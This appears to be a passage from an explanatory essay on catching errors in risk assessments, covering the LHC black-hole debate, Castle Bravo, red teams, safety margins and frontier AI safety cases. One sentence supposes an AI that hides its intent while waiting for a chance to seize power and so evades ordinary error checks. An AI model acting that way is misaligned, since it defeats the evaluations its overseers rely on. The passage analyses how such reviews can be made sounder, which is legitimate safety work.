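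Choosing a checker from a different company isn't enough either. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was compared with. Ghanem suggests measuring independence directly by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws someone else planted. If it misses 30% of the builder's flaws but only 10% of the planted ones, it probably shares the builder's blind spots.

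According to Ghanem, two studies in 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers, and both found that these programs, too, often failed together.

Most of these experiments used short questions with known answers, so they don't show how often models would miss the same flaw in a long safety case. But they do show that agreement between several models isn't the same as several independent reviews. Ghanem recommends combining AI reviewers with tools that work differently, such as machine-checked proofs, which can catch errors in a calculation even when language models miss them.

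### Testing, repeating and attacking an argument

Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk model against smaller, more common events. A model of asteroid impacts, for instance, should predict how often both small and large asteroids hit the Earth. If it predicts one small impact a year and ten occur, nobody should trust its estimate for large impacts.

Checking predictions against smaller events works less well when the disaster would have a different cause. There were no minor black-hole accidents for physicists to count before they switched on the collider. Similarly, a company could check its predictions about everyday AI mistakes, but an AI waiting for a chance to seize power might make no more of these mistakes than a safe AI.

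Ord and colleagues consider repeating the work probably the most effective way to remove many errors. Knight and Leveson's results support this for programming mistakes, since comparing one program with another picked at random would have exposed about 98% of its failures. But people who repeat a calculation from the same model will repeat the model's mistakes. A second team could have checked every sum behind the Castle Bravo bomb and still left out the lithium-7. Ord and colleagues therefore also want people to estimate the risk using different theories and models.

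Their last suggestion, for which they cite the physicist Francesco Calogero, is to split the assessment between opposed teams. A "blue" team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a "red" team of devil's advocates tries to show that there is a danger. The teams then criticize each other's work over several rounds and revise their estimates. This should reduce unconscious bias, which can affect people who want to stop an experiment as well as those who want to run it.

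The collider debate included some criticism of this kind, although nobody had organized it. In August 2008, two months after Giddings and Mangano released their analysis, Rainer Plaga argued that black holes might be catastrophic if they lasted for a while before decaying. *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) replied to him the same month. But unorganized criticism depends on somebody taking an interest, and the gap in the Brookhaven report went unnoticed for five years. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends appointing outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in a company's safety case.

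Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the probability of error by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they offer no measurements to support this. A reduction that large would take a very good red team. Suppose an argument has a 3% chance of a serious flaw, and the team would find nine out of ten such flaws. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls by one order of magnitude, to about 0.3%. A second team with the same success rate would lower it to about 0.03%, but only if the two teams tended to miss different flaws.

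One could estimate how often a red team finds flaws by planting errors for it to find, as Litvak did with AI reviewers. The estimate would be too high if real flaws were harder to spot than planted ones. If a red team does find a real flaw, the repair will need its own review, as Tegmark and Bostrom's repair of the Brookhaven argument did.

### Safety margins

A safety margin leaves room for errors in the assessment. If an engineer makes a bridge strong enough for twice the expected load, a small mistake in estimating the traffic is unlikely to make the bridge collapse.

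Giddings and Mangano built margins into their argument by assuming the worst case wherever they were uncertain. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth but as slowly as possible inside a star. They also assumed that cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons.

Ord and colleagues warn that cautious estimates are not enough. An analyst can choose the worst value for every parameter in a model and still leave out something important. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected at most 8 megatons. A 50% margin would have prepared them for 12, but the explosion reached 15.

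A margin in the final figure also doesn't replace confidence in the argument, as Bishop and colleagues showed for the tenfold margin in the Sizewell B debate.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out all its abilities, and for people getting around its safeguards. The code also mentions the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, which is the kind of evidence needed to estimate P(¬A).

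The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. A company could base the margin on its own testing record. For example, if its earlier tests sometimes underestimated a model's success rate on dangerous tasks by a factor of three, the company could act when the measured rate reached a third of the level it considered unacceptable. That margin would cover errors like the earlier ones, but a new kind of error could be larger.

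Another approach is to set a warning threshold below the level of real danger, as Anthropic has done for automated research. If its July 2026 models have already crossed that threshold, as METR thought plausible, the company has less room for error when it assesses its next models.
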